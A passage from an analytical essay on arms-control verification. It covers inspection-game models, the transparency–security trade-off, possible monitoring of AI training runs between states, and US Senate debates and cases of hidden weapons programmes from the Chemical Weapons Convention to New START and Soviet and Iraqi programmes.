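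His other example is less favorable to monitoring. An improved indicator reads "guilty" for 46% of cheaters instead of 44%, and for 10% of honest rivals instead of 20%. Cheating rises slightly, from 12.5% to 14.3%. The government can now avoid most false accusations by being more cautious, so it becomes more cautious, and its chance of accusing a real cheater drops from 46.7% to 46.2%. Both sides still prefer the new indicator, because false accusations fall from 24% to 10%. Someone who cares only about the amount of cheating would see this as support for the cover objection. The government in the model would not, because it also cares about wrecking a treaty over a false alarm.

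O'Neill also asked what happens when cheating becomes more expensive. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash near southern Africa that looked like a nuclear test. Some people argued that the sea there was too rough for anyone to choose it, but a government that wanted to hide a test might choose it for exactly that reason. Under O'Neill's assumptions, the added expense always matters more than the appeal of an unlikely site, so the rival cheats less and the observer is right to ask for more evidence before accusing it. This bears on the worry that a ban drives tests into underground cavities. If hiding a test in a cavity is expensive, there should be fewer tests, and analysts who become harder to convince are not necessarily complacent. But O'Neill treats the extra expense as given and leaves the quality of the evidence unchanged, so his result does not account for the way a cavity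 muffles the signal.

### What inspectors see besides violations

None of these games includes what a state loses by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman's theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) centres on that loss. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

Coe and Vaynman's model begins with what happens without an agreement. One state arms in secret and keeps foreigners out, and the other tolerates this, arms in return or attacks. The two could avoid these outcomes with a deal that rewards the first state for not arming. In what they call a closed deal, the second state relies on its own intelligence. In an open deal, the first state also admits inspectors or hands over information.

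If the small discount for delay is left out, a closed deal can work when

$$[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G-k$$

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, *k* is its cost, *G* is how much better success is than punishment, τ is the detection probability and *S* is the largest reward the deal can offer. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, either because the other side detects the attempt or because the attempt succeeds and the new weapons become known. Suppose λ is 20%, *k* is 1, *G* is 30 and *S* is 10. The temptation is then 5, so τ must be at least 37.5%. If intelligence gives only a 25% chance of detection, no closed deal is possible and the first state has to open up.

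A deal also requires that inspections not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. The monitored state can foresee this and will refuse that much access. If it can safely allow only enough access to bring detection to 35%, there is no deal, although both states would have preferred one. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. They show that without it, some deal is always possible, however tempting cheating is. Even if the monitored state could quickly build a decisive weapon, good enough monitoring would leave the monitoring state no worse off militarily than it would be with no deal, and both would save the cost of the arms race.

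One historical test of the theory is arms control between the world wars. The great powers agreed, without inspections, to limit large warships, which take years to build in shipyards that spies can watch. They did not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Britain resisted the inspections such limits would have needed, partly because inspectors would have seen how little equipment it had. In 1933 the First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if this became known.

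The INF Treaty is their main example of a trade-off that became milder. The missiles it banned travelled on mobile launchers that could evade satellites, so intelligence alone was not enough. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that Nitze later argued against, then concluded that it could not accept them. The final treaty opened one production plant to inspection, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones.

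In Iraq the trade-off stayed severe. Inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that hid his weapons programmes, but that office also protected him from assassination, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed these visits even after it had suspended the programmes. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and it contributed to the invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman's basic model leaves out such false alarms. They say that a modest number would not change their results, but in Iraq the demand for inspections produced the misleading evidence. Monitoring can therefore leave a government worse informed by making an innocent state look guilty, which is the opposite of the error described in the cover objection.

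Coe and Vaynman judge deals against what each side would do without one, so their theory supports using that baseline. It cannot show that agreements improve on the baseline, because it assumes that openness never lowers detection, which anyone who accepts the cover objection would reject. They apply the comparison to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They think critics of that gap overlooked the possibility that Iran would have refused any deal that opened the bases, since access would have helped the United States choose targets.

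The arms races they study account for almost 40% of military spending in the past two centuries, but the trade-off may explain only part of those races. Governments also fail to reach agreements because they do not want them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it.

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how civilian uses, like those of the fermenter, affect the prospects for an agreement. In Daley's summary, the prospects depend on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can count them. Biotechnology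 is hard on both counts, because inspectors have to look closely to tell what a plant is for, and doing so exposes commercial processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Daley adds that this only partly explains why the treaty banning biological weapons has no standing inspection system, since governments also quarrelled over export controls and research on defences.

The objection that an agreement gives cheaters cover is most plausible for technologies like these, because a cheater can hide inside a lawful industry. But lawful industry also hides a weapons programme from satellites when there is no agreement. Between the wars the United States ruled out limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify the line between civilian and military industry, and the absence of a treaty did not make that line any clearer. An agreement gives cover if analysts become less suspicious of a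 plant once its owner has declared it, but they lose nothing if they treat the declaration as one more claim to check.

Vaynman has since applied the trade-off to new surveillance technology. In a seminar described in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, she argued that the information used to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. Remote sensors and automated analysis may extract more secrets from the same data, even if they keep inspectors out of sensitive buildings. For this reason she thinks the monitoring side needs to be able to show that it controls the information it collects.

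### Why the problems may feed one another in AI

Daley argued in August 2026 that in AI these difficulties reinforce each other. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs and let monitors check them. Chinese officials might limit what they hand over if they notice that regular reports on computing use would show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and that records of chip failures would show how reliable the country's data centres are. American analysts would then be less certain that China is complying, and American opponents of the agreement would use the doubt to demand more access. That demand would confirm the Chinese fear of spying, and the cycle would repeat.

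Better analysis can prevent an agreement. Suppose national intelligence detects 25% of cheating and deterrence needs 30%. Each inspection adds one percentage point and reveals one of the host's secrets, and the host will give up at most ten. Ten inspections bring detection to 35%, so a deal is possible. Now suppose that AI tools double what each inspection adds to detection but also let the visitors learn five secrets instead of one. The host will allow only two inspections, and detection reaches 29%, which is too low for a deal. If the tools had doubled both the detection gain and the secrets revealed, the host would have allowed five inspections and detection would again have reached 35%. Daley's claim that a technically stronger monitor can reduce the room for agreement can therefore be true, depending on how much faster leaks grow than detection. Nobody has measured either for AI. The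 monitored state also has to guess what a rival might extract from stored data with future systems, and it will probably assume the worst.

Daley calls his remedy "filterability". Monitors would collect evidence of compliance in a form they can separate from everything else, and the inspected side could check what they had kept. He says that whether this can work for the largest AI systems against a hostile state is conjecture. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, also lists the trade-off between transparency and security first among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

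The loop depends partly on the standard that governments apply. American opponents of an agreement can keep raising their demands because any remaining doubt counts against it. A government that compared the agreement with what it would know without one would have no reason to demand more access just because some doubt remained. Legislators do not have to accept that comparison, and Daley expects some of them to present impossible requirements as engineering questions.

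Daley assumes that each government wants warning of what the other is doing. He accepts that this assumption fails if a large lead in AI would be decisive and lasting, because the leader would then have no reason to give up surprise. Coe and Vaynman's result allows a deal however decisive the weapon, because their deal compensates the state that holds back, while Daley's governments exchange only warnings. For AI, the compensation might have to be enormous, and the leader would have to believe that it would continue.

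He mostly explains why a good agreement may never exist, not why a signed one would leave a government worse informed. But one of his points supports the cover objection. Better algorithms can let a developer get more capability from the same computation, so a state could declare its runs, stay below the threshold, pass every check and still produce the kind of model that the agreement was meant to prevent. Analysts reassured by the clean record would be worse off than if they had no record and kept worrying.

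Monitors may discover a banned run too late to stop it, after the developer has trained and copied the model. In the inspection game, *D* should therefore count only the cheating that monitors would catch before training ends, unless the punishment afterwards is severe enough to outweigh the benefit of having the model.

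## What intelligence agencies told legislators before ratification

The models show how much monitoring would have to achieve. The intelligence officers who already watch the rival are best placed to estimate how much it does achieve. Before US senators vote on a treaty, which needs the support of two thirds of those present, they ask these officers what they expect to see. The answers on the Chemical Weapons Convention were unusually full because several witnesses compared what the United States would know with and without the treaty.

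### "Severely limited" and "a net plus"

The United States and 129 other countries signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. It bans making, holding or using chemical weapons. Each party declares its weapons, the places where it made or stored them, and civilian plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals. Inspectors from a new body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), visit declared sites routinely, and any party can request a challenge inspection.

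Joining the Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to give up fewer military options than most treaties do, because President George H. W. Bush had decided in 1991 to deter chemical attacks with conventional forces. The argument over ratification therefore depended more than usual on what the monitoring would add, though some senators still wanted to keep a small chemical arsenal.

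In August 1993 the intelligence agencies jointly wrote, in a classified National Intelligence Estimate later made public in part, that their capability to monitor compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention was "severely limited and likely to remain so for the rest of the decade". A country determined to keep a small secret programme could thwart challenge inspections by using the delays and access limits that the convention allows. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994) gives the agencies' three reasons for their judgement. The world has a great many chemical plants, most of them make legitimate products, and most of what the convention bans is easy to hide or disguise.

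Yet in May 1994 the head of the arms control staff under the Director of Central Intelligence told the same committee that "we see the Convention as a net plus" for warning of chemical threats. He expected the OPCW's data to help more as they accumulated.

The two statements are compatible. If, for example, the agencies would detect 10% of hidden programmes without the convention and 15% with it, their capability would be severely limited and the convention would still be a net plus. The committee similarly wrote that, with 157 countries signed up by then, the question was whether the convention was "sufficiently better than no Convention at all".

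John Kerry, a member of the committee and later secretary of state, thought its report had not answered that question directly enough. In his additional views, he distinguished the agencies' confidence that they could catch cheating from whether they would learn more or less about foreign chemical weapons if the United States joined. He also asked whether joining might damage a particular kind of intelligence, or intelligence about one important country, even if the total improved. Debates about the baseline often skip this question. The United States would be worse off if it learned a little about fifty countries but lost a source in the most dangerous one.

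Kerry said it was permissible to infer from the classified estimate that the convention would improve American knowledge overall and cause no unacceptable loss. The published testimony supports the first inference well. For the second, outsiders mostly had to rely on his word and that of John Holum, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who said the convention would not interfere with national intelligence in any way.

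Both sides quoted the testimony that James Woolsey, the Director of Central Intelligence, gave on 23 June 1994. Kerry cited his remark that the agencies had to search for chemical weapons programmes "with or without the treaty", and that the convention would be "a new tool to add to our collection tool kit". Opponents cited his refusal to claim "high confidence in our ability to detect noncompliance, especially on a small scale". Both quoted him accurately, but Kerry was comparing the convention with having no agreement, while the opponents were judging it by the standard of effective verification.

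### Where the agencies expected to learn more

The agencies told the committee that declarations would not add significantly to American monitoring, because a state was unlikely to cheat at a declared site doing routine work. They were more confident about weapons that a state admitted to having, because inspectors would record and seal the stocks, then take samples as the state destroyed them. The committee thought the easiest significant violation would be for a state to keep some of its old weapons without declaring them.

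Declarations looked more useful in the earlier calculation, where finding a controlled item at an unlisted place was itself evidence of a violation. That still holds for a shell full of nerve agent, but a list of chemical plants gives few clues to where a small store might be hidden. Finding an unlisted plant is also weaker evidence, because the plant might fall below the convention's reporting thresholds and be legal. Consultants working for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency complained that those thresholds were well above a militarily significant amount of agent.

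The agency thought that a state would have difficulty completely hiding a programme as large as the Soviet Union's, which had produced at least 40,000 metric tons. The committee did not find this very reassuring, because a country that only wanted to fight its neighbours might need 100 tons or less, which a plant making 10 tons a year would produce in a decade. The convention was therefore unlikely to meet Nitze's standard.

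The committee and the executive branch expected intelligence on chemical weapons to remain patchy under a worldwide ban, but thought an occasional success would be more useful because officials could use it to demand an explanation or a challenge inspection. The executive branch also hoped that the ban would make people readier to expose their own government's programme. It took some encouragement from recent press revelations in Russia and Bulgaria, although the committee expected little from countries without a free press. If this effect is real, an agreement improves a state's own intelligence as well as adding inspectors.

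The executive branch did not expect inspectors to find a "smoking gun", since a violator would not let them find one. It argued that a state that obstructed inspectors would deepen suspicion, because the convention obliges the inspected party to make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. The committee agreed that governments should act on well-founded doubts without waiting for proof. This would raise the chance of detecting a violation, but also the chance of a false alarm. Iraq later showed this risk when it obstructed inspectors after suspending its programmes.

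Some of the new information might never reach Washington, because members of the OPCW's governing council would not necessarily see the raw data that inspectors collected. The committee warned that this would impede American monitoring. A separate agreement with Russia would have sent American inspectors to Russian sites, but the two governments had not managed to bring it into force.

United Nations inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were the nearest thing to a trial of the convention's inspections. Lieutenant Colonel Karen Jansen, an American officer who had led one of the teams, argued that a trained inspector can tell when something is wrong at a site, and that Iraq had failed to hide a good deal despite months of warning. The 1993 estimate drew the opposite lesson, because those inspectors had far wider powers than the convention would give and still could not fully account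 for Iraq's chemical weapons. Both were right about what had happened, but the estimate compared the inspections with complete knowledge, while Jansen compared them with what a cheater could have hidden if there had been no inspections.

The strongest evidence for the cover objection concerned Russia. Under a 1989 memorandum, Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and inspect each other's sites. The Soviet Union declared 40,000 tons. American estimates and three Russian scientists contradicted this figure, and American officials believed Russia had a newer weapons programme that it had not admitted. So far the exchange had helped by giving the Americans a formal claim to compare with their own intelligence. The memorandum also provided for 15 inspections, some at undeclared sites. But after Russia delayed the next stage, the Americans cut the number to 10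 in March 1993 and dropped the undeclared sites, hoping to "jump-start" the arrangement. That November they cut it to five.

The Americans had other motives as well, including worries about admitting Russians to private American companies. Even so, officials had actually given up monitoring to keep an agreement alive, whereas most of the testimony was about what they might do. They still had their satellites and whatever the Russian scientists told them, so the episode does not show that they ended up below the baseline.

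### The argument of April 1997

The convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 whether or not the United States had joined. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) records the hearings held that month. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, said the treaty was "worse than nothing" because it would give Americans a false sense of security, rejecting what he called supporters' best argument, that a defective treaty was better than nothing. Dick Cheney, who had been defence secretary when the negotiations ended, wrote that Americans would be told the country had "dealt with the problem of chemical weapons" and would become complacent.

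James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, thought the weak point was enforcement. Iraq had openly used gas in the 1980s despite a 1925 ban, and Western governments had ignored it even though there were photographs to prove it. He doubted that they would respond better to ambiguous evidence about a factory. If he was right, a cheater in the inspection game would face no penalty even when detected.

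On 9 April, Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that nobody could verify a ban on production, because a plant that makes permitted chemicals can also make weapons. Kerry replied that this "can happen today, without the treaty". His reply answers the complaint that the convention left a gap, but not Helms and Cheney's argument that Americans would stop paying attention to it.

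Porter Goss, the Republican chairman of the House intelligence committee and a former intelligence officer, made a more careful case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 17 April. He agreed with George Tenet, the acting Director of Central Intelligence, that inspections and data exchanges would help intelligence analysts, and said the convention would be "undeniably valuable" if information were the only test. But he thought senators should base their decision partly on whether the agencies could monitor compliance, and Tenet had just said that their ability to do so "probably is still not very good".

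Goss then argued that monitoring the convention would use up scarce intelligence effort. He said treaties get high priority, and the agencies can end up tracking specific technical provisions when they should be filling gaps in what they know. Their budgets had shrunk while demands on them had grown. He was especially worried about terrorists, since the Aum Shinrikyo cult had made sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. He said it would be sad if monitoring the convention created a false sense of security and cost the United States some of its capacity to deal with such groups.

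The argument about diverted effort is a real challenge to the claim that an agreement can only add information. Its strength depends on how much effort would move, and Goss gave no estimate. Suppose treaty work lowered the share of hidden programmes that intelligence alone detects from 40% to 36%, with no change in false alarms. Inspectors could make up the loss by catching only one in 16 of the programmes that the agencies then missed. If the share were halved, as in the earlier example of a cut satellite budget, inspections would have to be far better, and nothing the agencies said about hidden stockpiles suggested that they would be.

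A large diversion of intelligence officers seems unlikely, because Woolsey had described the search for foreign chemical weapons as a job that his officers would do anyway. Only the extra requirement of judging compliance takes them away from other work. Using terrorism as the example also weakens the case a little, since the convention requires every party to make it a crime for anyone on its territory to produce chemical weapons.

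Ronald Lehman, who had run the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency when the negotiators finished the text, testified later the same morning. He asked why the United States should let rogue states accumulate chemical weapons legally, which would leave no basis for tough action when the weapons were found. Under the convention, a photograph of a new nerve agent plant would be evidence of a breach, whereas without it many governments would be entitled to build such a plant. The convention would provide this advantage even if it revealed nothing new, and better satellites could not replace it. But the advantage depends on other governments caring about the breach, and Schlesinger doubted that they would.

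Lehman also admitted that badly run inspections could produce false results in either direction and that people might expect too much of them. He thought the real issue was whether the tools were "worth the costs."

William Odom, a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency, said he would vote for the convention if it had no verification at all. He expected foreign intelligence services to recruit some of the inspectors, and he thought the reporting rules would burden American companies while most other countries ignored them. Kerry complained that the treaty's opponents contradicted one another, since some called the inspections too weak and others called them too intrusive. Odom's position was consistent, because he wanted the ban but would rather rely on American intelligence than let inspectors into American factories.

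Another objection concerned trade rather than intelligence. Articles X and XI of the convention encourage members to trade chemicals and protective equipment. Douglas Feith, another former Pentagon official, imagined a German or Chinese company selling an advanced chemical plant to Iran. If Washington protested, the seller's government could reply that Iran was a member in good standing, or at least one "against whom no violation can be proved". He pointed out that Russia had already cited a similar provision of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to defend selling Iran a reactor.

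This is a concrete form of the cover objection. Supporters replied that the United States could keep its export controls, and that most of the countries that coordinated such controls had ratified the convention without giving them up. That answered the objection well for American exports but less well for other countries' exports. Perle said he could support the convention if the two articles were corrected, though he did not expect much from it. He thought a ban on production could not be verified, but that was evidently not his decisive reason for opposing the convention.

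The Senate approved the convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. It had first removed a condition that would have kept the United States out until the president could certify that the agencies had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations. If the condition had stayed, the agencies' own estimate would have blocked ratification. Most senators were willing to join without effective verification as Nitze had defined it.

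### Secret tests compared with open ones

Two and a half years later the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. The press had reported that CIA analysts could not monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported the chemical convention, said he had little confidence that the treaty's verification and enforcement would dissuade other countries from testing. Supporters argued that the United States would have to watch for foreign tests anyway, and that the treaty would add a network of more than 300 monitoring stations, dozens of them in Russia and China, and a right to request inspections.

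In 2002 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, more systematically compared a world with no test ban, one in which everybody obeyed a ban, and one in which some states cheated as much as they could without being detected. The committee judged that, once the monitoring network was complete, nobody could be confident of hiding an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons, even if they tried to muffle it. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

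The committee then considered what a state could gain by secretly testing below that limit. The states most capable of hiding a test, such as Russia, already had advanced weapons and would learn little from very small tests. States with little experience would find it harder to hide their tests and would struggle to learn much from them. Without a ban, all of these states could test openly at any size. The committee concluded that the worst case without a treaty was far more dangerous for the United States than the worst case of secret testing under one.

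This conclusion is about the weapons rivals would end up with. If the United States cared only about information, it might prefer no ban, because analysts learn a good deal from a large open test. The committee preferred the treaty because it would rather rivals had worse weapons, even if they kept a few small secrets.

The Academy's second report, in 2012, found that detection had improved and that American national technical means were better than the international network. The network was still useful because the United States could discuss the network's data openly when it did not want to reveal its own. According to the report, Russia or China would likely need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy a new kind of strategic weapon beyond its past experience, and monitors would probably detect those tests.

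By then, the treaty's members had built and were running most of its monitoring stations, although it had not entered into force. The United States was therefore already receiving much of the treaty's information without having ratified it. Ratification by the remaining countries would mainly add on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the treaty is in force.

### The protocol that the United States rejected

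The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while it was a party. In the 1990s the convention's members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that the United States would not accept the draft and that editing could not fix it.

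Mahley said the protocol would not improve the United States' ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons, and would put defence research and company secrets at risk. He thus accepted that the protocol should be judged against what the United States could verify without it, and claimed that it failed that test. Fred Iklé, who had presented the 1972 convention to the Senate as head of the arms control agency, had taken a similar view four years earlier. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the convention could not be verified but was useful as a statement of opposition to such weapons, and that it had put Iraq in breach of an agreement it had signed. He thought that adding inspectors would be ten times as dangerous under the biological convention as under the chemical one because of what they could steal.

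The agencies' reasons for pessimism about chemical weapons apply even more strongly to biological ones. Chemical inspectors can check whether a plant holds too much of a listed substance, but living organisms multiply, so a small sample can become a large stock and the quantity on the day of a visit means little. Mahley's claim is therefore plausible for routine visits to declared laboratories. It is harder to accept for investigations of suspected sites, because the members had no working arrangement for short-notice visits and even an occasional one would have added something.

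In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had been running secret research on biological defence, some of it close to the limits of what the convention permits. This does not show that Mahley was wrong about the protocol, but it gave the United States another reason not to want foreign visits, however much the Americans might have learned about other countries.

### New START

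When senators debated New START in 2010, the United States had recent experience of inspecting Russian nuclear forces, unlike in the other debates. Those inspections had stopped when the previous treaty, START, expired in December 2009. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told senators that without the new treaty the United States would rapidly lose insight into Russian developments and have to plan for the worst case. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said that from an intelligence perspective the country was "better off with" the treaty.

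Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, read the agencies' classified estimate and said the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads. He pointed out that ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons would sample only 2 or 3% of the Russian force.

A small sample can still catch widespread cheating. Under the treaty, the host told inspectors how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. Suppose Russia had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and lied about them. If each check had an independent 10% chance of finding a false count, ten checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one, and thirty checks over three years would have had a 96% chance. If Russia had lied about only 2% of its missiles, ten checks would have had an 18% chance. Although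 Bond was right that inspectors could not confirm the total, they could make it risky to exceed the total by a wide margin, as long as Russia could not predict which missiles they would choose or alter those missiles in time.

Robert Gates, the defence secretary, wrote that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way under the treaty. He cited both the inspections and the design of American forces, since submarines at sea would survive whatever Russia hid. His claim met Nitze's standard, but partly because the design of American forces made the standard easier to meet, so his assurance and Bond's complaint could both be true.

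Supporters also used the argument about diverted effort in the treaty's favor. They said that without inspectors, the United States would have to use more satellite time on Russian bases and less on other places, including the wars it was then fighting. The argument is more convincing here than it was against the chemical convention, because the United States was going to count Russian missiles in any case. Whether a treaty diverts effort or saves it depends on whether it creates new things to check or makes an existing job easier.

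The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010. Russia stopped participating in 2023.

### Who was testifying

Intelligence officials have interests of their own when they answer such questions. If they promise to catch cheating and then miss a programme, they take the blame, so they have reason to sound pessimistic about detection. They also work for a president who usually wants the treaty ratified, which gives them a reason to sound positive about its benefits. And they bear little of the burden of obtaining new information, because companies pay for much of the inspecting and other agencies deal with foreign spies. One would therefore expect cautious officials in a supportive administration to say "severely limited, but a net plus" whether or not the gain was large.

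Statements that went against a witness's interests are better evidence. The agencies told the committee that declarations would add little, even though their president was asking the Senate to ratify. Goss opposed the convention but accepted that its inspections and data would help intelligence analysts. The two admissions are consistent and suggest a modest improvement on what national intelligence would know without the convention, mostly from inspections and the right to object to what intelligence had already found.

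Nobody outside the government could tell how modest the gain was. In public, officials used phrases such as "net plus" and did not give the probability of detecting violations with and without the treaty. The fuller assessments stayed classified, and senators who had read them reported what suited their case. In 1994 Kerry told readers that they could infer from one secret estimate that the chemical convention would improve American intelligence. In 2010 Bond cited his reading of another when he said that the warhead limit was unverifiable. The two senators may both have been accurate, since Kerry was addressing whether a treaty would improve intelligence and Bond whether compliance could be verified, but voters could not check either claim.

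## Weapons programmes hidden by members of an agreement

Five cases of hidden weapons show what the monitoring of agreements missed, which officials could only predict before ratification. For each case, it is useful to know what the agreement required, what the state hid, who found it and how, and whether membership made discovery easier or harder. The effect of membership depends on what outsiders would have known without the agreement, and in several cases the evidence does not settle that.

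A missed programme supports the cover objection only if membership of the agreement helped to hide it. If the monitoring was merely too weak to find it, other governments knew roughly as much as they would have without an agreement.

| Case | What the agreement required | What the state hid | Who found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet Union, from 1972 | No biological weapons, but no declarations or inspections | A weapons programme with about 65,000 staff | A defector |
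| Iraq, to 1991 | No nuclear weapons, and inspection of declared nuclear material | Uranium enrichment and bomb design | Inspectors with special powers after a war |
| North Korea, 1992 | The same as Iraq | How often it had separated plutonium | Inspectors, then satellites |
| Russia, 2010s | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The 9M729 cruise missile | American intelligence |
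| Syria, from 2013 | Declaration and destruction of all chemical weapons | Part of its chemical weapons programme | Inspectors, then investigators of later attacks |

### A ban without monitoring

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and the convention took effect in 1975. A British draft had provided for on-site verification, but American and Soviet negotiators dropped that provision from the final text. The Soviet Union therefore gained respectability as a member without having to admit inspectors.

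The Soviet Union had been hiding biological weapons for decades before the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the start of the programme to about 1928. In 1938 Marshal Kliment Voroshilov said publicly that the country was ready to use bacteriological weapons in retaliation, which the Kremlin considered a serious indiscretion. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, before the convention existed, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger programme around genetic engineering. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded them, apparently because he saw military money as the way to rescue Soviet biology. The convention caused neither the programme nor the practice of hiding it.

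American intelligence from before the convention gives an unusually clear view of what a government would know without it. In *The Enigma of Soviet BW*, a secret CIA article apparently from the 1960s, Lexow and Hoptman reported "no firm evidence" of an offensive Soviet programme despite a considerable effort to find some. A report based on German wartime files had named Vozrozhdeniya Island in the Aral Sea as a test site. In 1957 high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings there, including a walled compound with tracks leading to five towers. Analysts at first took this as confirmation, but later had doubts because the test grids looked too small, there was no suitable airfield, and people seemed to be living downwind on the next island. Lexow and Hoptman also thought that a highly developed weapons system should have come to light by then, as the Soviet nuclear and chemical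 ones had.

The island was the Soviet Union's open-air test site for biological weapons. Analysts had photographs of it but could not tell what it was for, even though there was no ban on possessing such weapons and no Soviet signature to reassure them.

In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons, and this informed President Nixon's decision that year to give up the American ones. Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, says the CIA was "far off the mark". But she also writes that Soviet commanders had come to think biological weapons less important in the late 1960s, until Ovchinnikov changed their minds, which gives the CIA's judgment some support. Either way, both the CIA's mistake and the American renunciation came before the convention, so critics cannot blame the convention for disarming only the honest side.

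The convention may have given the Soviet Union some cover after an accident in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military compound in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, recount that the first public report came that October from a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts then re-examined satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found signs, missed until then, of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

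The Soviet government blamed tainted meat for the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the case, told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported this explanation. Other scientists pointed out that the leak might have come from defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows, so the agreement did offer an innocent explanation for a violation. But Meselson's doubts had more to do with the quality of the evidence, most of it second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and the American government had damaged its own credibility. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a 1980s booklet from the Defense Intelligence Agency, accused the Soviet Union in a single sentence of running an offensive programme and of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia. Investigators never substantiated the toxin charge. Meselson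 changed his mind about Sverdlovsk after he was able to visit in 1992 and 1993.

Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Koblentz (2009), who studies biological weapons, considers the intelligence on the programme "better than commonly understood". Both can be right, because the agencies knew the programme existed but badly underestimated its size. Soviet membership of the agreement had not silenced the United States, which in the 1980s repeatedly and publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating it.

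The convention became useful to the Americans and British once they had Pasechnik's account. Their ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow in May 1990. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes internal Soviet papers from those months. In one, the defence minister objected to exchanging any information with the Americans because it would contradict the claim that the country had never had biological weapons. The foreign minister kept denying everything, but the pressure led to the first British and American visits in January 1991, which left the visitors more suspicious than before. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

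Later visits revealed even more. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian front organisation, had defected in 1992, but the CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce. When Americans got into plants such as the one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, they found what Smithson calls "astonishing production capacities". Getting inside settled a question that satellites and a well-placed defector had left open, which suggests that the main problem was the lack of inspections.

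The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. The Soviet health minister visited former American biological weapons laboratories in 1972 and complained that the tour was superficial. Soviet scientists later told interviewers that the KGB had assured them the Americans were still making such weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a finding that an American deception campaign in the late 1960s had encouraged this belief by falsely implying a clandestine programme. Thorough inspections in the United States would have made the belief harder to hold, though Soviet leaders who wanted the weapons might have ignored the results.

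It remains unclear whether the convention led the CIA to put less effort into Soviet biology after 1972, since some of the CIA's reporting from those years is still classified. But the agency had also done poorly before the convention, and nothing in the record ties its later errors to Soviet membership.

### Iraq's uninspected buildings

Iraq became a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to make nuclear weapons, to declare its nuclear material and to let IAEA inspectors check the declaration. The inspectors went to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, where Iraq had declared two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. According to an IAEA article, these four places took up just over a quarter of the site. Iraq worked on enriching uranium and designing a bomb in other parts of Tuwaitha and at sites that inspectors never visited.

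In November 1991 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had shown no significant diversion of the material under inspection, but that Iraq had still got round the system (Hansard, 1991). The inspectors had mostly been right about what they checked, but their reports covered only four facilities, so it was risky to treat them as clearing the whole country.

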